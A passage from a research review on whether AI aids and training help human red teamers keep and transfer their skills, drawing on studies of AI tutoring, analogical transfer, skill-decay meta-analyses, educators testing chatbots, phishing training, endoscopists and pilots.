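Fan explains why such comparisons can mislead. A researcher can assign people a kind of help, such as answers or hints, but each person decides what work to do with it. One programmer may paste in an assistant's code without reading it, while another may check every line. The trials that Fan reviews randomized the help or access to it, but none randomized the work. The Turkish trial therefore shows that giving students an unrestricted chatbot lowered their test scores, but not that the students who copied the most answers did badly because they copied.

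Liu and colleagues' second experiment suggests how large this problem can be. People who said they had used the AI mainly for answers later solved 65 percent of problems alone, compared with 77 percent for those who never had AI. But the 37 people who had access and said they didn't use it solved 89 percent. The assistant can't have taught them this if they didn't use it. They were probably better at fractions or more determined, even though a short initial test showed no significant difference between the groups. Their 12-point advantage over people who never had AI is as large as the answer-seekers' disadvantage, so differences between people could explain much of that disadvantage too.

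Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) studied this choice with logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. They asked 124 people with university degrees to put six objects in order from a set of clues, first alone, then for 20 minutes with help available to some of them, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct place of one object and reduced the person's score by a fraction of a point. The researchers randomly assigned people to a small deduction per request, a larger deduction or no help at all, but those who could get help decided for themselves how much to request.

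People who had asked for help went on to place 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Using AI may have caused this gap, but so may differences between the groups. Everyone in the first group wanted help, and they may have found the puzzles harder or enjoyed them less. The second group combines 42 people who had no help available with 33 who could have asked for it and chose not to.

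Comparing people by the price they were assigned avoids this problem, but the result is much less clear. In the final phase, accuracy was nearly identical in the three groups (p = 0.91). People who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had no help and 87 for people who had been offered help at the higher price. Cheap help may therefore have left people slower, but there is no sign that it made them less accurate. There is no sign of either effect for the more expensive help.

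Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they had spent a larger share of the middle phase working alone. The number of requests they made was unrelated to improvement. Wu and colleagues call the first finding an association because participants chose how long to try before asking, and a keen participant might both try for longer and improve more. The estimate was also only just distinguishable from zero. Researchers could test whether trying first causes improvement by locking the help button for the first two minutes for some participants chosen at random. If it does, trainers could let people ask for as much help as they want, as long as they try first.

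In the board game experiment from *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people did better with AI but had no reliable advantage afterwards. Among 97 participants, those with higher aided scores tended to have lower unaided scores (a correlation of −0.307). Perhaps relying on the AI stopped people from learning, or perhaps weaker players relied on it more. Either way, a program that promoted the red teamers with the best aided scores could easily pick the wrong people for unaided work.

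### What this suggests for red-teaming aids

The table matches the kinds of help in these experiments with aids that red teamers use. The match is an inference, because nobody has tested it on red teamers.

| Kind of help | Similar red-teaming aids | Likely effect on later unaided work |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Ready-made prompts from an AI tool, or a file of prompts that worked before | Harmful if people use them without thinking, possibly helpful if they study why they work |
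| Worked examples | Transcripts with commentary, templates | Helpful to beginners, less so as they gain experience |
| Hints | Risk categories, starter questions, personas | Little harm, but perhaps little gain |
| Feedback on an attempt | Comments from an experienced colleague or an AI coach | Helpful in the short term, unknown after that |

A live score is hard to classify because it is feedback but gives only a number, while Kumar and colleagues' coach told people what to change. That may be why the live score in Walter's experiments, described earlier, did not lead people to the most effective approaches. A program that already has a live score could add a short comment after each conversation and test whether people improve faster.

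Suggested prompts are only partly like answers, because red teaming has no answer key. The assistant in Liu and colleagues' study could solve a fraction problem in one message. A suggested prompt often fails, and the red teamer then has to read the reply and decide what to do next, so she still gets some of the practice that a student who copies an answer misses. In Bartolo and colleagues' crowdworker study, suggestions were closer to real answers when the assistant had already tried them on the target model. If the analogy holds, tools that test their own suggestions would teach people the least.

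A red teamer who loses an aid also has more information than the students in the slide experiment, who couldn't tell how long their movement had taken unless someone told them. When Teresa's live score is gone, she can still read the chatbot's reply, and as a pharmacist she can recognize dangerous advice. She would be in the students' position only if a filter hid the reply or if she were testing for a kind of harm she didn't know well.

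The other difference is that the models a red teamer attacks change. The Turkish students took a test on the topic they had practiced, and the rules of fractions don't change. Teresa's old prompts soon go out of date, so she would lose little by forgetting them, and a test of what she remembers would exaggerate the harm of relying on a tool. But if she never learned to work out why a prompt had failed, a test on a new model would reveal this more than a test on the old one.

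Comforting a stranger is the task here most like red teaming, because each attempt is an open-ended conversation with a different partner. But the partners in that experiment wanted comfort, and the same six habits counted as good or bad with all of them.

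## Reviews of research on transfer and skill decay

Most trials that take an aid away test people within an hour, on the kind of task they have just practiced. A red teamer may need her skill a year later, on a chatbot that did not exist when she trained. Psychologists have studied how skills fade and how they transfer to new tasks for more than a century, and reviewers have combined hundreds of their experiments. The tasks range from chess to first aid but do not include red teaming.

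### Tasks that share parts

Around 1900, many educators believed that studying Latin improved attention and learning in general. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth challenged this belief in 1901. Bransford and Schwartz, in *Rethinking Transfer*, describe one of the 1901 experiments, in which people practiced estimating the areas of rectangles. The practice improved their estimates for rectangles but did little for their estimates for circles and triangles.

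Practice could have different results even for nearly identical sizes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimeters for an area of 41 square centimeters, but 3.1 for an area of 42. Thorndike and Woodworth found more large gaps like this than chance would explain, though with ten guesses at each size, any single gap could be chance.

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) concluded that practice on one task helps with another only where the two share "identical elements". For example, someone who learns that she usually guesses areas too low can correct for this with any shape, because the correction is the same each time. Knowing how big a 40-square-centimeter rectangle looks helps her less when she judges a circle.

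This theory is easier to apply afterwards than in advance. If an approach works on two chatbots, we can say that they shared a weakness, but a red teamer facing a new chatbot doesn't yet know which weaknesses it shares with the old one. The theory is still useful for the parts of her job she can compare beforehand, such as the subject matter and whether she can see the chatbot's replies.

### Noticing that an old solution fits

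People can also miss a solution that two problems share. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumor with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumor would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions at once. At most about 10 percent of students found it without help.

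Other students first read about a general trying to capture a fortress. The roads to it have mines that a large force would set off but a small group would not. The general therefore divides his army into small groups, which reach the fortress by different roads at the same time.

In one experiment, 27 students memorized this story and two irrelevant ones before trying the tumor problem. The researchers told 12 of them that one of the stories might help, and 11 of the 12 solved the problem (92 percent). Of the 15 who got no hint, three solved it (20 percent), and probably only one of those three had used the story.

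Both groups had recalled the story about equally well, so the students without a hint had the solution in memory but didn't think of using it. Students did better when they memorized only the fortress story. Of these students, 43 percent solved the problem before getting a hint, and 76 percent had solved it by the end. Pedone (2001) reports that in this line of research, typically about 10 percent of people solve the problem with no story and about 30 percent with a very different story, and that a hint adds roughly another 50 percentage points.

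These experiments were small and used one medical problem, but they suggest that some red teamers fail because they don't think to use an approach they already know. Suppose Teresa, the pharmacist in the earlier examples, learned an approach while testing for dangerous medical advice. The same approach would help her test whether a chatbot treats job applicants unfairly, but she doesn't think to try it. Her company might conclude that she needs more training when a reminder would be enough.

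A useful example can also lead people to think of fewer other solutions. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students who read the fortress story suggested an average of 1.17 other solutions to the tumor problem, compared with 2.12 for students who read no story. Red teamers given a worked example may therefore succeed quickly but come up with fewer different ideas. Detecting that drop would require counting distinct approaches as well as successes.

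People may also carry over a bad idea. When Gick and Holyoak asked students to solve the fortress problem themselves, some proposed sending small groups of soldiers down a single road, one after another. Of these students, 42 percent then suggested spreading the ray treatment over time, which would not protect the healthy tissue. Only 14 percent of the others suggested this. The students had chosen their own solutions, so the difference might reflect their usual way of thinking rather than an effect of the fortress problem.

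Trainers can help people notice when an old solution fits a new problem. According to Bransford and Schwartz, people transfer an idea more readily if they have seen it in several settings, whereas an idea learned in only one can stay tied to that setting. A trainer could show the same approach exposing failures in two or three unrelated subjects and ask trainees what the cases have in common.

### Learning faster on a new task

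Bransford and Schwartz argue that experiments like these make transfer look rarer than it is, because people must solve the new problem without looking anything up, asking a colleague, or trying something and revising it. They call this "sequestered problem solving", after juries that are kept from outside information. They propose also measuring how well earlier learning has prepared someone to learn the new task.

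In one of their studies, fifth graders and college students wrote plans to save bald eagles from extinction. Nobody in either group had studied the subject, and all the plans were inadequate. When the researchers asked the students what they would want to find out, the fifth graders asked about individual birds, such as how big they are, while the college students were more likely to ask about habitats, predators and the kinds of specialists a recovery plan would need.

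The college students' questions were probably a better start for learning about eagles. But these students were also years older, so their education may not have been the reason. The researchers judged the questions and did not follow what the students did next, so the comparison doesn't show whether the college students would have learned faster.

The idea suits red teaming well because red teamers can learn from a chatbot's replies. Suppose Teresa and a beginner each succeed in one of their first 20 attempts on a new model. By the end of the day, Teresa is succeeding in six of every 20 attempts and the beginner in two. A test of only the first 20 attempts would have found no benefit from Teresa's experience.

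The table shows what these ideas imply for the three kinds of change a red teamer may face. The entries are inferences, since none of the researchers studied red teaming.

| What changes | If transfer depends on shared parts | If it depends on noticing that an old solution fits | If it consists of faster learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Old approaches work where the two models have the same weaknesses | People readily try old approaches because the task looks the same, even where they no longer fit | Early attempts may fail, but trained people work out sooner how the new model behaves |
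| Harm category | Ways of working with the chatbot carry over, but knowledge of the old harm does not | People overlook useful approaches from another subject, and a reminder helps a lot | Trained people ask specialists better questions about the new harm |
| Safeguard | Much carries over to stricter refusals, but less to a separate filter that hides replies | People may treat a filter as an ordinary refusal and respond in the wrong way | Trained people identify the safeguard sooner, unless it hides the evidence they need |

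The ideas could all be partly right, but they suggest different remedies when a red teamer struggles with a new target. If reminding her of her earlier work sharply raises her success rate, she already had the skill. If it doesn't, a few more hours with the target would show whether she is learning faster than a beginner would.

### Distance in several directions

Researchers have argued for a century about whether far transfer happens. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), Barnett and Ceci argue that much of the confusion comes from comparing experiments that were "far" in different ways. They describe nine dimensions on which a new situation can differ from the original.

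Three of the dimensions concern what someone transfers. The skill may be a fixed procedure or a general principle. The improvement may be greater speed, greater accuracy or a better choice of approach. The person may have to remember the skill and recognize that it applies, or someone may tell her to use it. The hint in the tumor experiments changed only the last of these dimensions.

The other six dimensions describe the situation:

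- the subject matter;
- the physical place;
- the time since learning;
- the purpose, such as schoolwork or a job;
- whether people work alone or together;
- the form of the task, such as writing or speaking.

If Teresa moves from medical advice to hiring, the subject matter changes. If the company also tests her alone, without her list of examples, after six months away, the social setting, the demands on her memory and the time elapsed change too. The company could not tell from a low score which of these changes caused it.

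Barnett and Ceci's dimensions are harder to apply to a new model or safeguard. If Teresa switched to a new chatbot on the same afternoon, at the same desk, and looked for the same dangerous advice, little would have changed on those dimensions, but every approach she knew might fail. Red teamers also need a measure of transfer distance based on how the target behaves.

Barnett and Ceci conclude that substantial evidence of transfer exists under some conditions, but that researchers have not yet tested many of the most important ones. They consider it misguided to estimate one effect size for all far transfer. A single estimate for red teaming would have the same problem if it combined transfer to a slightly updated chatbot with transfer to an unfamiliar harm.

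### What trained people can do and what they will do

Workplace training resembles red-teaming courses more closely than puzzles about tumors do. In the meta-analysis *Transfer of Training* (2009, in print 2010), Blume and colleagues combined 89 studies to examine whether trainees' characteristics, the work environment and the training itself predicted how well people transferred their training to other tasks. They report that the field's measures are inconsistent and its results vary widely. Their review suggests what a red-teaming program should record about its trainees and their workplace, but the program cannot use it to predict what share of a skill will transfer to the job.

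Some of the inconsistency may come from mixing maximum transfer (what people can do at their best) with typical transfer (what they will do in ordinary work). Researchers who combined 144 papers found only a weak correlation between the two, but they urge caution because this result rests on a few studies with small samples.

The same researchers found that knowledge, skill at the end of training and general cognitive ability were better predictors of maximum transfer, while confidence, motivation, conscientiousness and support at work were better predictors of typical transfer. These are correlations, so they don't prove that more support would lead people to use more of their training.

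The reviews give a company a reason to look beyond test scores. If Teresa drops a slow but effective approach in an ordinary week because she has 200 conversations to finish, another course wouldn't help her much, but more time per conversation might.

Comparing test scores with work logs would help a company detect this problem, provided the targets were similar. A red teamer who does well on a weak test model and badly on a strong production model may be trying equally hard on both.

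### Chess, brain training and learning a job

The most discouraging evidence on far transfer comes from attempts to improve people's thinking in general. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues combined the results of earlier meta-analyses in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019). Most covered working-memory training, which exercises the ability to hold and use information for a short time. Others covered chess, music, video games, and games that involve physical exercise.

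Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks, which is near transfer. Effects on more distant abilities, such as reasoning or language, were small or absent. Correcting for placebo effects and publication bias reduced these effects to zero. This held for children, adults and older people.

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) shows that the measured benefit of training can depend heavily on the comparison group. Music lessons appeared to improve children's cognitive and academic scores by 0.25 standard deviations when the comparison group had no special activity, but by only 0.03 when it did some other activity, which could produce the same excitement and expectations. A red-teaming trial could similarly overstate the benefit of an exciting new course if it compared participants with people who got nothing.

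Sala and colleagues conclude that the lack of generalization is "an invariant of human cognition". That is a very broad conclusion to draw from studies that mostly tested whether a mental exercise improves general abilities. A red-teaming course has the narrower aim of making Teresa better at finding failures in chatbots, not at reasoning or mathematics.

Moving between chatbots may be closer to what Sala and Gobet regard as near transfer. Their examples are people who can use an iPhone because they know a Samsung phone, or drive an unfamiliar model of car. These are everyday illustrations, not experimental results, and the comparison is too optimistic for red teaming in one respect. AI developers, unlike car makers, change their products to stop approaches that worked before.

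Transfer to a new harm category may be harder. Sala and colleagues cite research in which experts' performance dropped significantly when they moved into a sub-field of their own area. So someone with years of experience in an occupation can still have narrow expertise.

The evidence on cognitive training applies most directly to courses that promise general benefits. It gives companies little reason to expect chess lessons or memory games to improve their red teams. It also casts some doubt on a course in "thinking like an attacker" that never uses an AI system. Sala and Gobet recommend teaching the specific skill people need, because general problem-solving lessons rarely carry over.

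Their work also supports the earlier caution about successful veterans. Chess players score higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, but there is little evidence that chess made them smarter. People with higher cognitive ability may be more likely to take up chess and do well at it.

### Three reviews of skill decay

Organizations often train people for tasks they will seldom perform. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, cites a study in which only 5 percent of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after their initial certification. Three large reviews have tried to estimate how much skill people typically lose when they don't use it. They report the loss as a negative effect size (d), so −1 means average performance fell by one standard deviation.

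| Review | Skills covered | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur and colleagues (1998) | Mental and physical tasks, many of them artificial | 189 data points from 53 articles | −0.01 immediately after training, −1.4 after more than a year |
| Wang and colleagues (2013) | Training relevant to organizations | 111 effects from 35 manuscripts | −0.38 on average, with no clear linear trend |
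| *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) | Skills that involve physical movement | 1,344 effects from 457 reports | Loss grows by 0.06 to 0.08 per month |

Across the 1998 review, longer gaps tended to go with larger losses (r = −0.51), but the losses did not grow as steadily as the review's endpoints suggest. In Tatel's table of the results, the average loss was 1.01 after one to seven days, 1.52 after eight to 14 days, 0.65 after one to three months, and 1.03 after six months to a year. The table's endpoints, 0.02 and −1.27, differ slightly from the review's, and each is based on only three data points.

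A decline can look uneven because the reviewers compared studies with short and long gaps between training and testing, rather than following the same people over time. If one researcher tests nonsense syllables after a week and another tests typing after three months, the typists may seem to have forgotten less, even though both skills decay steadily.

Tatel's dissertation shows how much the choice of studies affects estimates of skill loss. It applies the 1998 review's method to research from the same period but includes only skills that involve movement. For tasks scored on accuracy, the average loss within a week was 0.13, compared with 1.01 in the 1998 review. After more than a year, it was 2.51, compared with 1.27.

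Wang and colleagues also chose their studies differently. They wanted evidence that applied to organizations, and only eight articles appear in both their review and the 1998 one. They had no data on gaps longer than 180 days, where a slow decline would be easiest to see. Average losses for gaps of a day or more ranged from 0.24 to 0.84 without rising steadily, but longer gaps were associated with larger losses in an analysis that also considered the type of task. The lack of a clear linear trend therefore doesn't mean that time made no difference.

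*Procedural skill retention and decay*, the 2025 review, treats the time without using a skill as a continuous measure instead of sorting studies into groups. It estimates that people who don't use a skill lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months when scored on accuracy, 13 months when scored on speed, and 11 months when scored on both combined.

These figures are averages across very different results. In Tatel's earlier analysis of much the same research, the length of the gap explained only about 14 percent of the variation between studies in accuracy and 5 percent in speed. Nearly half the gaps were shorter than a week. A curve fitted the accuracy results better than a straight line, but it implied that people sometimes improve from not practicing. Tatel considered this implausible and reported the straight line.

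The reviews all find that people lose skill over long periods without practice. Their estimates of the loss differ largely because they cover different tasks and lengths of time, and none gives a rate that a red-teaming program could use. The 2025 review has by far the most data but excludes skills without a significant movement component. Typing is the only obvious movement in most red teaming, and it is not the skill a company needs to preserve.

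It isn't clear whether red-teaming skills should decay faster or slower than average, because red teaming is both a mental task and one whose conditions keep changing. Arthur and colleagues found larger losses on mental tasks (−1.15) than on physical ones (−0.75), which suggests that red teamers would forget more than the 2025 figures imply. But Wang and colleagues found smaller losses on tasks with constantly changing conditions (−0.20) than on those with stable ones (−0.61).

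Occasional practice may slow skill loss. Tatel found that accuracy fell more slowly, by 0.06 standard deviations per month, in studies where people had some opportunity to use the skill during the gap. Those studies may also have differed in other ways. A company that wants to keep former red teamers available could still reasonably offer them a small campaign every few months and test whether it helps.

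### Tests that restore the skill they measure

Suppose the company tests Teresa after three months away and again after six. The first test gives her 50 more attempts at red teaming. If she does well on the second, she may have remembered her original training, or the first test may have refreshed her memory. Tatel notes that many studies have this problem. Researchers can avoid it by testing a different group after each delay.

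A single test can also restore some of the skill if it is long enough. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Edgar Swift practiced typing for 50 days, stopped for more than two years, and then practiced for another 11 days. In such early studies, people usually returned at a lower level than they had reached before, but relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it. Averaging all their scores after the break would have mixed what they remembered with what they had just relearned.

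Teresa might likewise fail in her first ten attempts and then remember how she used to work. The company should report her early and late attempts separately. Her early results better measure what she retained. The later ones show how quickly she can become useful again, which may matter more if each campaign lasts for weeks. If the target rarely fails, though, the company would need early results from many people.

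The company should also record how long she takes. Tatel notes that people can trade speed for accuracy, so a change in either one alone may not reflect a change in skill. If Teresa returns with the same success rate but needs twice as long for each attempt, she has probably lost some skill that the success rate does not show. She might instead have decided to be more careful, so the instructions should tell her whether speed counts.

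### A loss of 0.38 as a success rate

An effect size is hard to picture as a change in a red teamer's results. One rough method uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose Teresa succeeds in 40 percent of unaided attempts when she finishes training. Her log-odds are

ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41.

Multiplying an effect size by about 1.81 puts it on this scale. Wang and colleagues' average loss of 0.38 becomes 0.69, and subtracting it gives

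−0.41 − 0.69 = −1.10.

Converted back to a percentage, this is a success rate of about 25 percent. The 1998 review's loss of 1.4 would instead give about 5 percent.

This conversion depends on strong assumptions and is not a forecast for red teamers. It assumes that underlying performance follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, and that each attempt succeeds when performance crosses a fixed threshold. It also applies an effect size based on the spread of scores between people to Teresa's rate, which describes one person's attempts. The effect size is an average from unrelated tasks, and the calculation assumes that the chatbot stays the same. The conversion shows only that a loss researchers would call moderate could matter a great deal to a company.

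### Forgetting and obsolescence

In most studies of skill decay, the task stays the same while people are away. If a soldier can't take a rifle apart after a year away, she has forgotten how, because the rifle hasn't changed. But a red teamer's method can fail even if she remembers every detail of it, because the developer has changed the model.

Forgetting and a change of chatbot can produce the same fall in Teresa's success rate. Suppose she succeeded in 40 percent of attempts before a six-month break, and afterwards succeeds in 25 percent on a saved copy of the old chatbot and 10 percent on its replacement. If the harms, the judge and her effort are the same, the fall from 40 to 25 percent is a reasonable estimate of forgetting, and the further fall to 10 percent comes from the change of chatbot. The company would need to vary which chatbot returning red teamers attack first, because practice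 on one could improve their results on the other.

The further fall may only mean that the new chatbot has fewer weaknesses, not that Teresa's methods are obsolete. Comparing her with a colleague of similar ability who kept working during those six months could help settle this. If the colleague succeeds in 30 percent of attempts on the new chatbot, it still has plenty of weaknesses, and Teresa probably lacks the methods for finding them. If the colleague also succeeds in only 10 percent, the new chatbot is probably just harder.

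Red teamers who have forgotten their skills need different training from those whose methods are obsolete. Reviewing old transcripts may help someone who has forgotten how to work through a refusal, but someone whose methods no longer work needs practice on the current model. The 2025 review's estimate that people lose half their gains in accuracy after 6.5 months is therefore a poor guide to when red teamers need retraining. If a new safeguard arrives after two months, even someone with a perfect memory may need to practice again. Forgetting an obsolete method may even help a red teamer, because she won't waste time trying it.

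Red teamers may also forget methods even if they never take a break. Tatel describes two main explanations for skill decay. One is that memories fade without use, and the other is that newer skills make older ones harder to retrieve. If interference matters in red teaming, someone who keeps up with every new model could gradually get worse at testing the old ones. That would be a problem for a company whose customers still use an older chatbot.

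## Field studies of people after training or long use of an aid

In most studies of skill decay, people practice a task and then stop, but at work people usually keep doing some version of the job, often with an aid. Researchers have studied this in educators, hospital employees, doctors and airline pilots. None were professional red teamers, but the educators had a similar task, which was to look for faults in chatbots.

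### Educators and a prompt template

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, studied 87 people in higher education who took an online course about AI. For the central assignment, each wrote a system prompt, the instructions a chatbot follows in every conversation, to build at least one chatbot for their own work, such as a tutor or an assistant that answers questions about a syllabus. The platform saved the prompts and conversations, so the researchers could see what people did instead of asking them. The record covers 214 chatbots and more than 17,000 messages, from February 2025 to July 2026.

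The course used videos and worked examples to teach the components of a prompt, such as a role for the chatbot, and broader strategies, such as including examples for it to imitate. Educators also had a starter template for the components, with blanks to fill in and some stock sentences, but no template for the strategies.

| What the course taught | In the template? | Share of prompts that included it |
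|---|---|---|
| Context, such as who the users are | Yes | 90% |
| A role for the chatbot | Yes | 88% |
| A workflow of steps to follow | Yes | 87% |
| Style, in the educator's own words | Yes | 66% |
| Guardrails, in the educator's own words | Yes | 50% |
| Worked examples to imitate | No | 31% |
| An instruction to reason step by step | No | 2% |

The template may not be the reason educators used its components and neglected the strategies. The researchers did not randomly assign educators to work with or without the template, and the components differ from the strategies in other ways. Nearly every chatbot needs a description of its users, but one that looks up office hours needs little reasoning, so educators may have skipped the strategies because they didn't need them. Some may also have known how to write a role or a workflow before the course, which had no pre-test to check this.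 To isolate the template's effect, the researchers could have given a random half of the educators a version with a slot for worked examples and checked whether they used more examples than the other half.

The researchers' counting method also makes the gap look larger. For style and guardrails, they counted only what educators had written themselves, but they did not apply this rule to the other components. Educators had left 27 of the 214 prompts as the unedited template, so the 90 percent figure for context must include some of these. Under the stricter rule, the shares were 66 and 50 percent, which are closer to the 31 percent for worked examples.

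The template stayed available, so these results don't show what educators would have written without it. They also provide little evidence about retention, since people built the chatbots as an exercise at the end of the second of the course's four modules.

### The tests that educators missed

Educators tested 83 percent of their chatbots, but the median educator held only three test conversations, and for 61 percent of the tested chatbots, all the testing took place on a single day. Only 14 percent of the chatbots went through repeated testing and refinement, the approach most like a red teamer's.

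Real users later held 902 conversations with 36 of the chatbots. Xiao and colleagues divided the users' messages into ordinary use and adversarial use, such as trying to get a tutoring chatbot to write an assignment. They then checked whether each educator had tried the same kind of message on the same chatbot. The educators' tests had covered 91 percent of the ordinary uses but only 26 percent of the adversarial ones.

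The 26 percent is a rough figure because it represents 6 of 23 combinations of a chatbot and a kind of misuse. But educators left out some important tests. Giving away full answers made up 38 percent of the failures in users' conversations and only 4 percent of those in educators' tests. In 92 percent of the users' cases, the chatbot's instructions already told it not to give direct answers. Most of the educators who wrote this rule had not tried to make the chatbot break it.

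This does not show that red-teaming skills fail to transfer, because the course taught people to evaluate a chatbot's replies, not to attack it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that educators naturally imagine the cooperative students they teach for. If so, more testing of the same kind might not help much. Chatbots with more test conversations failed no less often, but there were only 36 chatbots, and educators may have spent longer testing the ones that gave them trouble.

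Xiao and colleagues recommend teaching educators to test for the kinds of misuse that earlier users attempted. This would give educators something like a red teamer's list of risk categories. The list would probably help them cover more of the familiar misuse, but researchers would need a later test to find out whether educators also looked for problems that weren't on it.

### A phishing trial with changing emails

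Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send fake ones and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this approach on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months in 2023. Each month, every employee received one of ten fake emails. The researchers randomly assigned about a fifth of the employees to see only an error page if they clicked, and the rest to get one of four kinds of lesson.

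On average, employees in the trained groups clicked on the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. The choice of email made a much bigger difference. A message about an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8 percent of people, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8 percent.

This is a good test of whether training carries over to a new target, because the emails changed and the untrained group received the same ones. Without that group, an employer that sent the vacation email first and the password email last could have credited its training with cutting the click rate from about 31 percent to 2 percent. The benefit varied between emails. About 1 percent of trained employees clicked on a warning about their login, compared with 3.4 percent of untrained ones, but around 31 percent of each group clicked on the vacation email.

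The small effect may reflect how people received the lessons more than how well they could learn. Employees got a lesson only if they clicked. They completed 24 percent of the lessons and closed the page immediately more than a third of the time. Red teamers who had signed up for a course would probably pay more attention.

People who finished an interactive lesson had 19 percent lower odds of clicking on later emails than people who were shown one but didn't finish it. Ho and colleagues think the lessons themselves may have helped, because people who finished a static page had no such advantage. But finishing an interactive lesson required answering every question, so the people who finished may have been more careful to begin with.

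The study also compared employees by how long ago they had taken a separate security course, which everyone had to take once a year, with different due dates. Those who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had taken it more than a year earlier. The odds of clicking changed by a factor of 0.998 for each additional 30 days (95 percent confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000), at most a slight fall.

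That could mean that people remembered the course perfectly, or that it never affected their clicking in the first place. The study's design makes it impossible to know which, because everyone had to take the annual course and the researchers did not randomize when people took it. Similarly, if red teamers scored the same one month and twelve months after a course, the result would be ambiguous unless the company had also tested people who never took it.

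Other phishing trials are not much more encouraging. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month trial of 14,000 employees, run by Lain and colleagues, in which people who received lessons did worse than people who didn't. Laboratory studies have had better results, but their volunteers often spent several minutes on the training.

### Endoscopists on days without AI

Endoscopists pass a camera through a patient's colon to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland became worse at finding adenomas without AI after using it. Their four clinics introduced the AI in late 2021, then turned it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared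 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations before and 22.4 percent after, a drop of 6 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI assistance may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If AI caused the drop, it probably didn't do so by making the doctors forget how to find adenomas. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they still did nearly half of their examinations in the second period without AI.

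However, the patients had changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, so the clinics could take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age group and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

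The results with AI add to the doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, less than the 28.4 percent they had found without it a few months earlier. In a previous trial, the same AI had increased detection by about a fifth, which would have raised 28.4 percent to about 34 percent. The later rates with and without AI would both be low if the later patients had fewer adenomas, or if the doctors had lost skill in a way that also affected their work with AI.

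Detection rates fell most where they had been highest. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. The best performers may have had the most skill to lose, or the pattern may reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones even when nothing has changed.

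A longer study in Japan found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one center for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The study compared 4,712 examinations of similar patients. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and the others stayed about the same. The center had no group of doctors who never used AI, so the study can't rule out that the doctors who improved might have done so as much, or more, without it. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

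The overall detection rate may also be the wrong measure. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without AI. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The difference could also have arisen because the two groups of patients were less alike than the matching implied. Attack success rates have the same weakness as the overall detection rate, since they count trivial and serious failures alike.

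In another letter, which has the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination, such as seeing more of the colon's surface. They call this skill reallocation. A red teamer who relies on suggested prompts might likewise get worse at writing them but better at judging replies, and a test of writing alone would measure only the loss. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI turned off but do not test whether this works. In reply to them and other critics, the Polish team said its study was meant to generate hypotheses, not definitive conclusions.

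### Pilots without their automation

Airline pilots have used automation for much longer than endoscopists have used AI. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took away different automated systems. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, 73 percent of them in airplanes with a computer that handles navigation.

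The 16 pilots' ability to control the airplane by hand was mostly intact, even though only two said they ever practiced with all the relevant systems off. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires. Without the navigation computer, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed this part of the test without a significant error.

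The pilots still knew how to use the older navigation equipment, since 15 of them tuned it correctly. Their more serious mistakes were failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Red teaming depends heavily on this kind of thinking, and a suggestion tool can take over much of it.

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns pilots of instrument faults, then introduced three faults. Nearly all the pilots noticed something was wrong, but for two of the faults, about a third failed to check the other instruments. Pilots who said they practiced dealing with puzzling readings did no better. The researchers suggest that this practice may cover only a few familiar faults. If so, red teamers who rehearse a fixed set of examples could have the same problem when they meet an unfamiliar safeguard.

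Pilots whose minds wandered more during the navigation test also made more errors (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues think some may have stopped following the flight closely when the computer was navigating, and lost the skill as a result. This explanation is tentative because the study had only 16 pilots, and those whose minds wandered more might have been inattentive before they used automation.

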